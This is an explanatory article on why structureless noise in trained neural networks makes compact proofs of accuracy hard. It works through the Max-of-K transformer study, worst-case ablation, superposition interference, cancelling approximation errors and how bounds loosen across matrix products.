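# Structureless noise as an obstacle to proofs about neural networks

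## Proofs about a trained network and what an explanation leaves out

A neural network is a long calculation whose constants, called weights, come from training rather than from a programmer. Researchers usually judge a network by running it on a sample of inputs and counting the right answers. This gives no certainty about inputs outside the sample, and a network that does well on nearly all of them may still fail badly on a few that nobody tried. A mathematical proof could cover every input, so some people who work on AI safety want proofs about networks.

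A proof that checks every input is as long as the list of inputs, and for any network of practical use that list is far too long. A shorter proof has to draw on some understanding of how the network works. Mechanistic interpretability, the field that analyses trained networks to find the algorithms inside them, provides this understanding as an explanation, which is a simplified account of how a particular network computes its output, precise enough to calculate with. The part of the network that the explanation leaves out usually looks like small random numbers that make no difference to the behaviour, but a proof about the real network still has to deal with them.

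Many people share the intuition that it is hard to prove things about neural networks. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) give a specific reason in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. They argue that explanations only approximate the weights, and that the hard part is reasoning efficiently about the "structureless noise" left over. They came to this view by writing 102 different kinds of proof about one very small network.

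The difficulty remains in later work. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026), a follow-up with Gross as a corresponding author, shows how one could in principle build a proof from a crosscoder, a tool that re-expresses a network's activity at many layers as a combination of learned features. The method gives informative bounds within single layers of a small story-writing language model, but the error terms for the whole model are still too large for the bound to be informative.

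### What counts as a proof

The statement to prove has the form "this network's accuracy is at least *b*", where *b* is the bound. Accuracy here is the fraction of all possible inputs, weighted equally, that the network answers correctly. The same form works for other scores and other weightings of the inputs. Gross and colleagues measure how tight the bound is by dividing *b* by the true accuracy, so a ratio near 1 means a tight bound. A bound near zero is vacuous, meaning true but uninformative.

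Earlier work on verifying networks mostly proved local robustness, meaning that small changes to one given input do not change the output. Proving a bound on accuracy is more ambitious because the bound covers the whole range of inputs.

The proof itself has two parts. There is a program C, which takes a set of weights and returns a number, and there is an argument Q, a piece of ordinary mathematics, which establishes that for every network M′ of the given architecture

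C(M′) ≤ accuracy(M′).

Running C on the weights of the actual network M yields *b* = C(M), and Q guarantees that *b* is a valid bound. In the Max-of-K work C is a piece of Python code and Q is an argument on paper. (One gap remains between them. Q is about real numbers, while a computer runs C with rounded ones, and Gross and colleagues leave the closing of that gap to later work.)

The explanation of the network helps whoever writes the program C decide which parts of the weights to compute exactly and which to treat roughly, but it does not appear in the inequality. Because Q holds for any weights, a mistaken explanation leads to a program that returns a disappointingly low bound, but never a false one.

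Q has a fixed length and is short compared with the weights of even a modest network. A full proof must also include a step-by-step record of running C, so that someone else can check that C returned *b*, and this record makes up nearly all of the proof's length. Gross and colleagues therefore treat proof length as the amount of computation needed to run C, which they measure both in floating-point operations and by how fast it grows as the network and its input get bigger.

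In episode 40 of the podcast AXRP, Gross stressed that this is the computation needed to check a proof, not to find it. The months a researcher spends studying the network don't count, and neither does a computer search that turns up a useful fact, provided that the fact takes little computation to verify. Some of the paper's proofs, for example, rely on a table that lists how far the largest number in a sequence must exceed the others for the network to be reliably right. Computing the table in the obvious way takes longer than testing the network on every input, but only the work of storing and confirming it counts toward the proof.

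The brute-force proof is at one end of the scale. C runs the network on every possible input and returns the fraction it gets right, so the bound equals the true accuracy, and Q is trivial because the two sides of the inequality are equal by definition. At the other end, C returns 0 without using the weights. This bound is also valid, since accuracy can't be below 0%, and it takes almost no computation.

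Between the extremes, the accuracy that can be proved rises in a straight line with the computation used, even without any understanding of the network. For example, testing the network on half of the inputs, chosen from those it gets right, proves at least 50% accuracy with half the computation of testing them all. An explanation is useful if it leads to a proof that beats this line, either with a better bound for the same computation or the same bound for less. For this reason *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), a study of what makes an interpretability explanation good, treats compact proofs chiefly as a way of grading explanations that come from elsewhere. A tighter bound indicates a more accurate explanation, and a proof that takes less computation indicates a simpler one. Gross told AXRP that his own project had similarly shifted from trying to get proofs to trying to measure understanding,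 largely because the proofs were so hard to get.

### The Max-of-K model

The network is a very small version of the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models. Its task is to read K numbers and output the largest. In the main experiments K is 4 and the numbers run from 0 to 63, so the vocabulary has 64 tokens and there are 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs. Gross and colleagues chose K = 4 because it was the longest sequence for which they could still run the brute-force proof, which gives the true accuracy.

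They trained 151 copies from different random starting points, each on 384,000 random sequences, less than 2.5% of all possible sequences. Training each copy took under an hour on a single processor. The copies' mean accuracy over the full set of inputs was 0.9992. An average copy gets about 13,000 sequences wrong, so no proof can establish a lower bound of 1 on its accuracy.

The model has one layer with one attention head and no MLP, the block of neurons that follows attention in ordinary transformers.

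1. An embedding table E turns each token into a vector of 32 numbers (32 is the model's "width"). The model adds a further vector that depends on the token's position in the sequence.
2. The attention head compares the last token, the query, with every token in the sequence, the keys, itself included. It multiplies the query's vector by a matrix Q (no relation to the argument Q above) and each key's vector by a matrix K, takes the dot product of the results, and divides by √32. This gives one attention score per key.
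3. A function called softmax turns the scores into weights that add up to 1. The weight on key *i* is exp(score *i*) divided by the sum of exp(score *j*) over all keys *j*, so a small lead in score becomes a large lead in weight.
4. Two more matrices, V and O, transform each token's vector, and the head averages the results using the attention weights. A last matrix U converts the average into 64 numbers called logits, one for each possible answer. The query's own vector also goes straight to U by a side route, which turns out to matter very little.
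5. The answer is the token with the highest logit.

Up to the softmax, this is only matrix multiplication, so one can multiply E, Q, K and E again into a single 64-by-64 table that holds the score of every key token for every query token. The paper calls this attention-score matrix EQKE. Both copies of E include a position vector. The query-side copy uses the vector for the last position, and the key-side copy uses an average over positions. Similarly, E, V, O and U combine into a table that gives the effect on each logit of attending to each token.

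Gross and colleagues worked out their explanation by examining one copy and then confirmed it on all 151. According to this explanation, the head attends more to larger tokens, meaning only that it gives them more weight, and it copies whatever it attends to.

When a key token goes up by one, its attention score rises by about 1.24 on average, almost regardless of the query, which multiplies its attention weight by about 3.4. Attending to a token copies it by raising its logit more than any other, except when the token is below about 7. This exception seldom matters, because it can decide the answer only when all four numbers are that small, which happens in roughly one sequence out of ten thousand.

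For the sequence 12, 40, 7, 39, the average step in score gives the token 40 about 77% of the attention and 39 about 23%, leaving almost none for 12 and 7. The average that reaches the logits therefore comes mostly from 40, and the model answers 40.

Checking all 16.8 million sequences takes about a minute, so a shorter proof would save little time. But each further number in the input multiplies the count of sequences by 64. By the paper's estimate, the brute-force proof for Max-of-20 would need about 2¹⁴⁸ operations, roughly 2⁷⁰ times as many as it took to train GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. (In the interview, Gross compared it to training GPT-4, which by that estimate is far too low.) Brute force would be even less feasible for language models, which read thousands of tokens at a time and choose from vocabularies of tens of thousands.

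### The remainder

"The head attends more to larger tokens" becomes something to calculate with once it says what the attention-score matrix ought to look like. If the score depended only on the size of the key, and the query merely scaled it, then every entry would be a product of two numbers:

score(query, key) ≈ *a*(query) × *s*(key),

where *a* is nearly the same for all 64 queries and *s* rises steadily with the key. Mathematicians call such a matrix rank one. It takes 128 numbers to write down, where the full table takes 4,096.

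The real matrix equals the explanation's rank-one matrix plus a remainder that is small by comparison. Gross recalled in the interview, with a little hesitation, that replacing the real matrix with the rank-one matrix makes the model perform slightly better. By the ordinary standards of interpretability, then, the remainder does nothing. But its entries are not zero, and they appear roughly random.

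"Structureless noise" refers to a remainder in which nobody has found a pattern and which seems not to affect the behaviour under study. The phrase is a section heading in the paper by Gross and colleagues, though the current abstract uses "structureless errors". Elsewhere they describe components that "defy mechanistic understanding and appear to us as 'noise'". Calling them noise therefore does not imply that the numbers are random in a deeper sense.

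The remainder is a problem only when the proof has to be shorter than the multiplication of the four matrices. Otherwise, a computer can multiply them out, subtract the rank-one part and look at all 4,096 entries, which takes little computation for a model of this size. Gross's target was a proof whose length grows only in proportion to the number of weights, probably the shortest worth hoping for, since C must read the weights at least once. Within that limit, C cannot compute the remainder of the product. It has to work from facts that take less computation, such as the sizes of the separate matrices, and conclude from these that the product would have been harmless.

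### Ablation, and why a proof has to assume the worst

Interpretability researchers already use ablation to test the parts of a network that an explanation ignores. They overwrite the values of those parts, run the network again and check whether the behaviour remains. Zero ablation replaces each value with zero, mean ablation with its average over many inputs, and resampling ablation with its value on another input drawn at random.

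The Max-of-K paper itself uses this test. In addition to the attention-score matrix, a smaller term that depends on a token's position in the sequence contributes to the scores, but the explanation doesn't use it. When Gross and colleagues set this term to zero, mean accuracy went from 0.9992 to 0.9993, which they reasonably took as evidence that the term is unimportant.

Replacing the value of one part of a network gives only limited evidence, and *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) collects the standard objections. Zero is an arbitrary replacement, and it may be a value the part never took during training, in which case the rest of the network is running under unfamiliar conditions. Averages and random samples are less artificial, but they also test only a finite number of replacements, and an untested one could still break the behaviour.

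Worst-case ablation closes that loophole by overwriting the unexplained parts with whatever values hurt performance most. Gross and colleagues call it "pessimal ablation" and point out that a proof of the kind they write amounts to exactly this. The reason lies in the inequality that Q has to establish. Suppose that C computes the explained part of the scores exactly and knows only one thing about the remainder, namely that no entry is larger than some number ε. A great many networks share that explained part and that ε. On every one of them C goes through the same calculation and returns the same number, and Q requires this number not to exceed the accuracy of any of them. Hence

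*b* ≤ the lowest accuracy among all networks that look the same to C.

Even if the actual network is the most harmless of these networks, the bound is no higher, because the calculation doesn't distinguish it from the others. The less C computes about the remainder, the more networks C can't distinguish, and the lower the worst-case performance among them is likely to be.

The sequence 12, 40, 7, 39 shows how this weakens the guarantee. In the explanation, the score of 40 is 1.24 higher than the score of 39. Zero ablation of the remainder leaves that gap unchanged. Resampling moves it slightly, up in some cases and down in others, and over many sequences the changes largely cancel. In the worst case, the remainder lowers the score of 40 by ε and raises the score of 39 by ε, which shrinks the gap to 1.24 − 2ε. With ε at 0.3, the guaranteed share of attention on 40 drops from 77% to about 65%.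 Once ε passes 0.62, a proof can no longer rule out that 39 gets more attention than 40, although this may never happen in the real network. The proof also has to assume the worst case for every sequence at once, even though the numbers in the remainder look random.

Hadad and colleagues arrived at a similar requirement, though they were not trying to bound accuracy. They study circuits, small sub-networks meant to explain some behaviour. They call a circuit patching-robust if its output stays within a fixed tolerance of the full network's output when the rest of the network is set to any values it can reach on inputs from a continuous region. Automatic verification software can certify this for the vision models they used. In their experiments, even infinitesimal perturbations could break circuits found by sampling-based methods. However, the certificates hold only for a chosen set of reference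 inputs, so they are narrower in scope than a bound on accuracy over all inputs.

Assuming the worst separately for each of 16.8 million sequences would take at least as much computation as brute force, so a compact proof has to deal with many sequences at once. The explanation guides the choice of what to leave open within each group. If C treats the attention weights as entirely unknown, the worst case puts all the weight on a wrong token and the bound is 0%. Gross and colleagues improve on this by keeping the largest token and the last token of the sequence fixed. They show, in effect, that if the model answers correctly when the other positions hold only 12s, or only 7s, or further copies of 40 and 39, then it also answers correctly on the mixed sequence 12, 40, 7, 39. The proof therefore only has to check sequences with at most three different tokens, whose number grows with the cube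 of the vocabulary size, apart from a modest factor for the input length. According to Gross, this step requires only the insight that the model gets its answer by attending to a single token, with everything else counted as error. The resulting proof runs in under two minutes even for Max-of-20.

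## Where the unexplained remainder comes from

A proof has to bound the whole remainder, but the remainder's origin determines whether anyone could shrink it first. Some of it consists of useless weights that training left small but not zero. Some is interference from features and circuits that the network needs for other inputs. And some is approximation error, made up of sizeable errors that happen to cancel.

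### Idle weights

Training starts from random numbers and adjusts each weight only as far as this improves the network's answers. Once a combination of weights has stopped affecting the answers, little pushes it to exactly zero. Most of the remainder in the Max-of-K model's attention-score matrix seems to have arisen this way. Gross and colleagues measured how large it is with singular value decomposition, which writes any matrix M as a sum of rank-one matrices:

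M = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + σ₃u₃v₃ᵀ + …

Each *u* has one number per row of M, each *v* has one number per column, and the squares of the numbers in each vector add up to 1. The *u*'s are perpendicular to one another, and so are the *v*'s. The multipliers σ are the singular values, in decreasing order. In the first term, the entry for a given query and key is σ₁ × u₁(query) × v₁(key), which has the same form as the explanation *a*(query) × *s*(key). Stopping after the first term gives the closest rank-one matrix to M. The squared singular values have the same sum as the squared entries of M, so each singular value shows how much of the matrix its term accounts for.

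The attention-score matrix is 64 by 64, but every score is computed through the model's 32 dimensions, so at most 32 singular values are above zero. Over the 151 models, Gross and colleagues found that the first singular value averaged about 7,800 and the second about 13. The first singular component also has the shape expected from the explanation. Its query-side entries average 0.1243, close to the 0.125 that each entry would be in a unit vector with 64 equal entries, and its key-side entries rise steadily with the size of the token.

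The remainder after the first term is a sum of at most 31 terms, none with a singular value above 13. For an average model, a typical entry of the remainder is at most 13 × √31 / 64, or about 1.1. Dividing by √32 to get attention scores reduces this to 0.2. The average step between neighbouring tokens is 1.24, so the remainder is much too small to make the model attend more to 39 than to 40.

Gross told AXRP that two terms describe the matrix more accurately than one, and that removing both leaves even less structure. To get tighter error bounds, he and his colleagues also removed the strongest patterns from the four separate factors, taking two patterns from each embedding matrix and one each from Q and K. The numbers left in the four matrices look like noise and are close to normally distributed.

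Other parts of the model also do little. The attention term that depends on a token's position has entries averaging 0.31, a quarter of the step between neighbouring tokens. When Gross and colleagues set this term to zero, mean accuracy changed by 0.0001, or roughly 1,700 of 16.8 million sequences, which is much smaller than the spread between copies of the model. This is a net change, so removing the term may have made the model wrong on some sequences and right on others. The direct path from the query to the logits has entries of about 2.5, whereas attending to a token raises that token's logit about 22 above the average of the others.

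### Interference from features in use elsewhere

The same model also contains unwanted contributions that nobody could simply delete, because the weights that produce them also copy other tokens. One table gives the effect on each logit of attending to each token. If the copying were perfect, each token would raise one logit and leave the other 63 alone, and the table would be the identity matrix, which has 64 equal singular values. The model's table passes through 32 dimensions, so at most 32 of its singular values can be above zero, and attending to token 40 must also shift some other tokens' logits. In one copy of the model that Gross and colleagues examined, the closest wrong logit usually trails the correct one by at least 7, although the average gap across models is about 22.

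Large networks do this on a far greater scale. A feature here is a property of the input that the network registers, such as a text being in French. A layer with *d* dimensions has room for only *d* directions at right angles to one another, but for vastly more that are nearly at right angles. A network uses superposition when it assigns features to these directions and so represents more features than it has dimensions. This works only if few features are active at once. *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (Adler and Shavit, 2024) cites researchers at Anthropic who identified about twelve million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a language model from 2024. Those researchers thought the full number was probably orders of magnitude higher.

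The cost of superposition is interference, which one can estimate by giving every feature a random direction, that is, a random vector φ of length 1. If features 1 to *k* are active, the layer's state is the sum φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φₖ. To find out whether feature 1 is active, a later part of the network takes the dot product of this sum with φ₁:

φ₁ · (φ₁ + … + φₖ) = 1 + φ₁·φ₂ + … + φ₁·φₖ.

The 1 is the signal, and the other terms are interference, each the overlap between two random directions. If we rotate the coordinate axes so that φ₁ lies along the first one, the overlap φ₁·φ₂ is the first coordinate of φ₂. The squares of the *d* coordinates of φ₂ add up to 1 and all have the same average, so the square of the first one averages 1/*d*. The overlaps are independent and are positive as often as negative, so their mean squares add. The total interference therefore has a mean square of (*k* −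 1)/*d* and a typical size of about √(*k*/*d*).

Suppose the layer has 1,000 dimensions and 10,000 features, of which 50 are active. The typical interference is √(49/1,000), or about 0.22, compared with a signal of 1.

Now suppose a proof uses only the largest overlap between any two features. There are about 50 million pairs, and with random directions the largest overlap is unlikely to exceed √(4 ln 10,000 / 1,000), or about 0.19. The proof has to allow for 49 overlaps of that size, all in the same direction, which gives a bound of about 9, some 42 times the typical interference. A factor of about 6 comes from using the largest overlap (0.19) instead of a typical one (0.03), and a factor of 7, the square root of 49, comes from assuming no cancellation.

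A more careful proof could use the actual overlaps (a later section discusses the computation this requires), but they wouldn't be enough to rule out errors. For any given feature, the 49 others that overlap with it most in one direction would together produce interference of about 4.5. If an input activated exactly those features, the network would misread the given feature. Excluding this case requires information about which combinations of features occur, which the directions alone don't contain.

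Choosing the directions carefully instead of at random reduces the typical overlap from 0.032 to 0.030 at best. The 10,000-by-10,000 table of all overlaps has ones on its diagonal, so its singular values add up to 10,000, and at most 1,000 of them are above zero. The squares of the singular values therefore add up to at least 100,000, and so do the squares of the table's entries. The diagonal accounts for only 10,000 of this, and spreading the rest over the other entries gives a typical overlap of at least 0.030.

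### Computing in superposition

Interference of 0.22 is harmless when a network reads a single feature, but it causes errors when the network reads many. If the network counts a feature as active whenever its reading exceeds one half, random interference makes an inactive feature look active about once in 80 times. With 9,950 inactive features, that is more than a hundred false readings per input. A network this crowded would need to correct these errors as it computes, or arrange its features so that they interfere less than they would in a random arrangement.

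*Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) proves that such cleaning is possible. In the paper, each feature is either 0 or 1, and a layer represents the features with interference ε if, on every input, a fixed read-off vector for each feature gives a result within ε of the correct value. The basic task is to compute, for every pair of features, whether both are active.

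The obvious way to compute whether two features are both active uses one neuron per pair of features. An alternative connects each neuron to a small random subset of the features and sets its threshold so that it responds only if at least two of them are active. To check a particular pair, one averages the outputs of the neurons connected to both features. Other active features disturb some of these neurons, but if the number of active features stays fixed, averaging reduces the error to the order of 1/√*d*, up to logarithmic factors, where *d* is the number of neurons.

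Networks with purely random weights achieve the same order of error with high probability. Hänni and colleagues conclude that a researcher can read a concept from a network's activity even if the network never uses it. A remainder may therefore contain legible features that do not contribute to the behaviour under study.

One layer's errors enter the next layer's input, so simply stacking layers could make the error grow exponentially with depth. To prevent this, Hänni and colleagues insert error-correcting layers. Each can take up to roughly *d*^1.5 features with interference of the order of 1/√*d*, provided that the interference is small enough to begin with, and return the same features with the interference divided by a large factor. A network that alternates computing layers with correcting ones can carry out a logical circuit many steps deep, with far fewer neurons per layer than the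 circuit has features.

The guarantee holds for all but a negligible fraction of the inputs on which few features are active at every step. A bound on accuracy could allow for these exceptions, but one would first have to prove that they are negligible for the network at hand. The theorems don't help much with that, because they describe the limit of very large networks and show that suitable weights exist, not that training has found them. For real networks, Hänni and colleagues mention an experiment in which small changes to the internal state of GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model, hardly changed its output. They call this weak evidence of error correction.

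A network can compute in superposition without interference. Adler and Shavit construct one that computes the same kind of pairwise logic with no error, provided that only a small, fixed number of features are active at a time. In most realistic cases, it routes the inputs through separate channels for different outputs, and the channels are themselves in superposition. They also prove that although *n* neurons can store a number of features exponential in *n*, the neurons can compute at most on the order of *n*²/log *n* features. According to Adler and Shavit, their later work indicates that similar channels emerge in networks that learn by ordinary training. If this holds more widely, some interference may be more orderly than the random-vector estimate suggests. However, the exact construction is built by hand, so it does not prove anything about a trained network.

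### Errors that cancel

A different kind of error arises when the explanation is a smooth piece of mathematics that the network only approximates. One example is a network trained on modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock face. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024), by Chun Hei Yip, Rajashree Agrawal, Lawrence Chan and Gross, explains the network's neurons as computing an integral, the area under a curve. Each neuron contributes one rectangle, and the total area of the rectangles approximates the area under the curve.

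The area under the curve 1 + sin *x* from 0 to 2π is 2π, or about 6.28. Eight boxes of equal width can approximate it, each as tall as the curve at the box's left edge. The boxes are too low where the curve rises and too high where it falls. The individual errors range in size from 0.08 to 0.29, but they cancel exactly, so the boxes' areas add up to 2π. A proof that used only the size of each error, and not its sign, would have to allow for a total error of 1.57, a quarter of the area.

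In the textbook case, the cancellation is easy to prove because the boxes are evenly spaced around the circle. In a trained network, the boxes are wherever training put them. Gross told AXRP that he and his colleagues know which points their network uses, but not why those points give such a good approximation. Overestimates in some places offset underestimates in others, but a proof can't use this cancellation unless we know why the errors usually have opposite signs. Gross described the resulting bounds as "kind of bad".

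Deleting weights can't remove these errors, because each error belongs to a neuron that also supplies a needed part of the sum. Deleting weights can't remove interference either, but interference comes from features irrelevant to the task, whereas these errors come from the mechanism that the explanation describes.

### How hard each source is to remove

In the same 2025 interview, Gross ranked the problems that randomness creates for proofs. He considered idle noise the easiest, but said it is still "quite challenging" to prove that the idle numbers have no effect in the worst case. Because the network doesn't need these numbers, researchers can try to remove them through training, and Gross was advising projects that attempted this.

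The next source is noise from other circuits. Training can't reduce all of it to zero without damaging what those circuits do on other inputs. Gross thought dealing with it would take something like derandomization, which means choosing the feature directions by a systematic rule instead of at random, so that the rule limits how much they overlap.

Beyond that he expected "similar examples", in which something happens to work on average and one would have to rearrange the network until it works systematically. He didn't name cancelling errors here, and the ranking doesn't formally include them, but they fit the description. There is a good reason to put them last. One can shrink idle weights without knowing what they are, and limit overlaps without knowing what the features mean, but to make errors cancel reliably one has to know why they cancel now. In the modular-addition network, Gross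 says he doesn't understand why they do.

In practice, a remainder alone doesn't show which sources produced it. For example, a sparse autoencoder approximates a layer's activity as a combination of a few learned features, and its error could come from all of the sources at once. Gross said he had not yet found anything that looked like a fundamental obstacle to scaling proofs up, but his remedies for the harder problems all involve changing the network, not just analysing it better.

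## How small errors grow into useless bounds

Further matrices multiply a remainder before it affects the network's answers. If a proof uses only the sizes of the numbers involved, its bound loosens at every multiplication, and these losses compound.

### One multiplication

Every entry of a matrix product AB is a sum:

(AB)(r, j) = A(r, 1) × B(1, j) + A(r, 2) × B(2, j) + … + A(r, m) × B(m, j).

Suppose each of the *m* terms has size *s* and is as likely to be negative as positive. The mean squares add, as they did for the overlaps between features, so the sum typically has size √*m* × *s*. A proof that uses only *s* must allow for every term having the same sign, so its bound is *m* × *s*. This bound is larger than the typical size by a factor of √*m*, which is about 5.7 for the 32 dimensions of the Max-of-K model and about 32 for a network with 1,000 dimensions.

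Measuring every entry of A and B individually does little to tighten the bound. If the entries are normally distributed, the absolute values of 32 terms still add up to about 3.6 times the typical size of their sum. The proof lacks information about which terms cancel. Getting that information for every entry of AB requires computing every term, which is the same computation as multiplying the matrices.

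### Ten multiplications

Now take ten square matrices of width *m* with independent, normally distributed entries of mean zero and variance 1/*m*. When one of them multiplies a vector of length 1, each coordinate of the result has a mean square of 1/*m*. The result has *m* coordinates, so its squared length is 1 on average. If *m* is large, a typical vector of length 1 still has a length close to 1 after all ten matrices.

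Some vectors grow more than this. The norm of a matrix is the largest factor by which it can lengthen any vector, and it equals the first singular value. For one of these random matrices it is close to 2. For a product of L of them, Penson and Życzkowski (2011), in *Product of Ginibre matrices*, worked out the distribution of the squared singular values in the limit of large *m*, and its upper end is at

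(L + 1)^(L + 1) / L^L.

A few squared singular values could still lie above the upper end of the distribution. *A simple proof of almost sure convergence for the largest singular value* (Nait Saada and Naderi, 2024) rules this out by showing that the largest one converges to that upper end. With L = 1 the formula gives 4, hence the norm of 2. With L = 10 it gives 28.5, so the ten matrices together can lengthen a vector by a factor of at most about 5.3.

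Suppose a proof uses only the ten separate norms. The norm of a product is at most the product of the norms, so the bound is 2¹⁰, or 1,024, which is about 190 times the true value.

The bound of 1,024 is too large because it ignores directions. The first matrix doubles a vector only if the vector points in one direction, and the doubled vector then points in a direction unrelated to the one the second matrix stretches most. To reach 1,024, the directions would have to match at all nine junctions between matrices. The figure of 5.3 is already a worst case over all input vectors. The bound of 1,024 adds a second worst case, over all the ways ten matrices with these norms could fit together, although the actual matrices fit together in only one way.

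The gap between the true norm and the bound widens quickly with depth L. For large L, the true norm grows only like the square root of L. For a hundred matrices it is about 16.5, while the bound from multiplying the separate norms is 2¹⁰⁰, or about 1.3 × 10³⁰.

Computing a norm exactly also takes some work. The Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of all squared entries, is faster to compute because it takes a single pass over the matrix, and it is never smaller than the true norm. Gross and colleagues know of no better bound that one can verify in every case in less time than a singular value decomposition takes. Random sampling does better if one accepts a small chance of error. For the random matrices above, the Frobenius norm is √*m*, so the product of ten such norms is *m*⁵, or about 34 million at a width of 32.

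### The spread within a row

The remainder of the attention-score matrix, which a short proof must bound, is also a product of matrices. Gross and colleagues removed the strongest patterns from the matrix's four factors, leaving four matrices that look like noise. They could then write the attention-score matrix as a sum of rank-one matrices, which take little computation to handle exactly, plus the remainder, which is the product of the four leftover matrices.

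A remainder in the attention scores can do harm only if it raises one key's score relative to another's, because softmax gives the same attention weights when all the scores in a query's row rise by the same amount. The quantity to bound is therefore the largest spread within any row of the remainder, where the spread is the row's largest entry minus its smallest. In the copy of the model that Gross and colleagues studied most closely, this is 1.85 before the division by √32. In the same units, the step in score between neighbouring tokens is about 7, almost four times as large.

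To bound the spread of AB without multiplying A and B, take a row *r* and two columns *i* and *j*. Then

(AB)(r, i) − (AB)(r, j) = Σₖ A(r, k) × [B(k, i) − B(k, j)].

The expression in square brackets is the difference between two entries in row *k* of B. It can't be larger than the spread of that row, whether it is positive or negative, so

spread of row *r* of AB ≤ Σₖ |A(r, k)| × (spread of row *k* of B).

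Gross and colleagues call this the "max row-diff" trick. If A has *n* rows and B has *p* columns, the work grows as *nm* + *mp* instead of *nmp*, because one computes the spread of each row of B only once.

A small example shows where the bound becomes loose. Let A be the single row (1, −1), and let B have the rows (2, 0, 1) and (2, 1, 0). Then AB is (0, −1, 1), which has a spread of 2. Both rows of B have a spread of 2, so the bound is 1 × 2 + 1 × 2 = 4. The bound is loose because it uses columns 1 and 2 in the first row of B but columns 3 and 1 in the second, while the difference between two entries of AB uses the same two columns in both rows.

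One can multiply the four leftover matrices until only two are left, then apply the trick once. This gives a bound of 7.94, or 5.67 after first removing the two strongest patterns from all four matrices. But even partial multiplication takes longer than reading the weights, so a proof whose length grows only with the number of weights has to apply the trick recursively. Computing the spreads of the rows of the last matrix, then multiplying them by the absolute values of the third, second and first matrices in turn, gives a bound of 97.

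The published figures for this copy of the model are below. The last column shows each bound divided by 7, which is the number of steps between neighbouring tokens that the remainder could cancel out.

| How the proof bounds the spread | Bound | Steps |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply all four matrices and measure the spread | 1.85 | 0.3 |
| Multiply all four and double the largest entry | 2.0 | 0.3 |
| Multiply until two are left, then max row-diff | 5.67 | 0.8 |
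| Norm of the full product, times √2 | 10.7 | 1.5 |
| Product of the four separate norms, times √2 | 43 | 6 |
| Max row-diff, applied recursively | 97 | 14 |
| Product of the four Frobenius norms, times √2 | 2,732 | 390 |

(The √2 is there because the difference between two entries of a row is the product of the row with a vector that contains one 1, one −1 and otherwise zeros. Such a vector has length √2.)

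The recursive bound is 52 times the exact value. It replaces three matrix multiplications, so each replacement loosens the bound by a factor of about 3.7 on average. This is somewhat less than the factor of 5.7 between the worst-case and typical sums of 32 terms of equal size.

With a bound of 97, the proof guarantees that the largest token gets more attention than a smaller one only if it is larger by at least about 14. In about 40% of the 16.8 million sequences, every number is either a copy of the largest or at least 14 below it. Gross and colleagues could prove a little lower accuracy with this bound, 31.6%, as expected, since a narrow lead in attention is not yet enough for a right answer.

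### The mean+diff trick

The bounds so far all go wrong by letting one quantity take different values in different places, although it has a single value in the real network. With separate norms, this quantity is the direction of a vector as it passes from one matrix to the next, and with max row-diff it is the pair of columns.

The same thing happens when a proof adds up contributions from different parts of the network. Suppose the sum is f(x, y) + g(y, z), and checking every combination of *x*, *y* and *z* would take too long. The simple method minimizes f and g separately and adds the results. But the two minima may require different values of *y*.

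For example, let *f* be 10 when *y* = 1 and 0 when *y* = 2, whatever *x* is. Let *g* be 0 or 1 when *y* = 1 and 10 or 11 when *y* = 2, depending on *z*. The sum *f* + *g* is never below 10, but the separate minima of *f* and *g* add up to 0.

If *z* has little influence on g, there is a simple repair. Let ḡ(y) be the average of g over all values of *z*, and move it across to f:

min [f(x, y) + g(y, z)] ≥ min [f(x, y) + ḡ(y)] + min [g(y, z) − ḡ(y)].

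In the example, ḡ is 0.5 for *y* = 1 and 10.5 for *y* = 2. The first minimum is now 10.5 and the second is −0.5, so the bound is 10, which is exact. The calculation still uses at most two variables at a time. Gross and colleagues call this the "mean+diff" trick. It is valid for any f and g, but if g depends strongly on *z*, it can give a worse bound than the simple method.

In the Max-of-K proofs, *y* can be a wrong answer. The direct path's contribution to that answer's logit depends on the query, and the attention head's contribution depends on the tokens it attends to. Without the trick, a proof combines the worst query for one wrong answer with the worst attended token for another. The trick is to average the direct path over queries first and add this average to the head's contribution for the same wrong answer. The proof then takes the worst case only over the deviation from the average,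 which is small because the direct path hardly depends on the query.

Choosing what to average requires knowing which variables matter to a component and which barely do, but this is much less than a full account of the model's algorithm. Comparing bounds with and without averaging can also improve our understanding of the model. When Gross and colleagues found that averaging the direct path over queries hardly changed the bound, they learned that the path varies little with the query.

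### What the shorter proofs give up

The table gives the accuracy that Gross and colleagues could prove with different strategies, averaged over the 151 copies of the model. The values come from the current version of their paper; an earlier version had higher ones for most of these proofs. Here *v* is the size of the vocabulary (64), *k* the length of the input (4) and *d* the width (32).

| Proof | Computation grows like | Proved accuracy |
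|---|---|---|
| Brute force | v^(k+1) · k · d | 0.9992 |
| Cubic | v³k² | 0.953 |
| Sub-cubic | v²k² + v²d | 0.702 |
| Sub-cubic without mean+diff | v²k² + v²d | 0.349 |
| Attention remainder bounded after partial multiplication | v²k² + vd² + v²d | 0.675 |
| Attention remainder bounded recursively ("quadratic") | v²k² + vd + v²d | 0.316 |
| Attention and direct path both quadratic | v²k² + vd + v²d | 0.283 |

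The cubic proof reduces every sequence to sequences with at most three different tokens. It takes about 34 million operations instead of 140 trillion, and its bound is less than five percentage points weaker, mostly because it assumes the worst-case token order.

The next step loses more accuracy. The sub-cubic proof can't go through all triples of tokens, so it works with pairs and takes the worst case over the third token, separately for attention and for copying. When the largest token is 40, for example, it might combine the attention that 39 would draw with the damage that some other token would do if the head attended to it, even if no single token could do both.

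This matters mainly when another token is close to the largest. In the copy studied most closely, attending to a smaller token can typically raise a wrong logit by about 43 relative to the right one, while the largest token usually puts the right logit ahead by at least 7. A token's attention weight falls by a factor of about 3.4 for each step it is below the largest, so a token three steps below can raise a wrong logit by only about 1. The proofs use the table of minimum leads to count only the sequences in which the other tokens are far enough below the largest. Most of the required leads are between 1 and 5.

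The remaining rows concern the matrices. Bounding the attention remainder by 5.67 instead of computing it lowers the provable accuracy by less than three percentage points, even though the bound is three times too loose, because 5.67 is still less than one step between neighbouring tokens. A bound of 97 covers 14 steps, and more than half of the provable accuracy is lost. A loose bound does little harm while it stays within the model's margin, but the looseness multiplies with each matrix, so the bound soon exceeds that margin.

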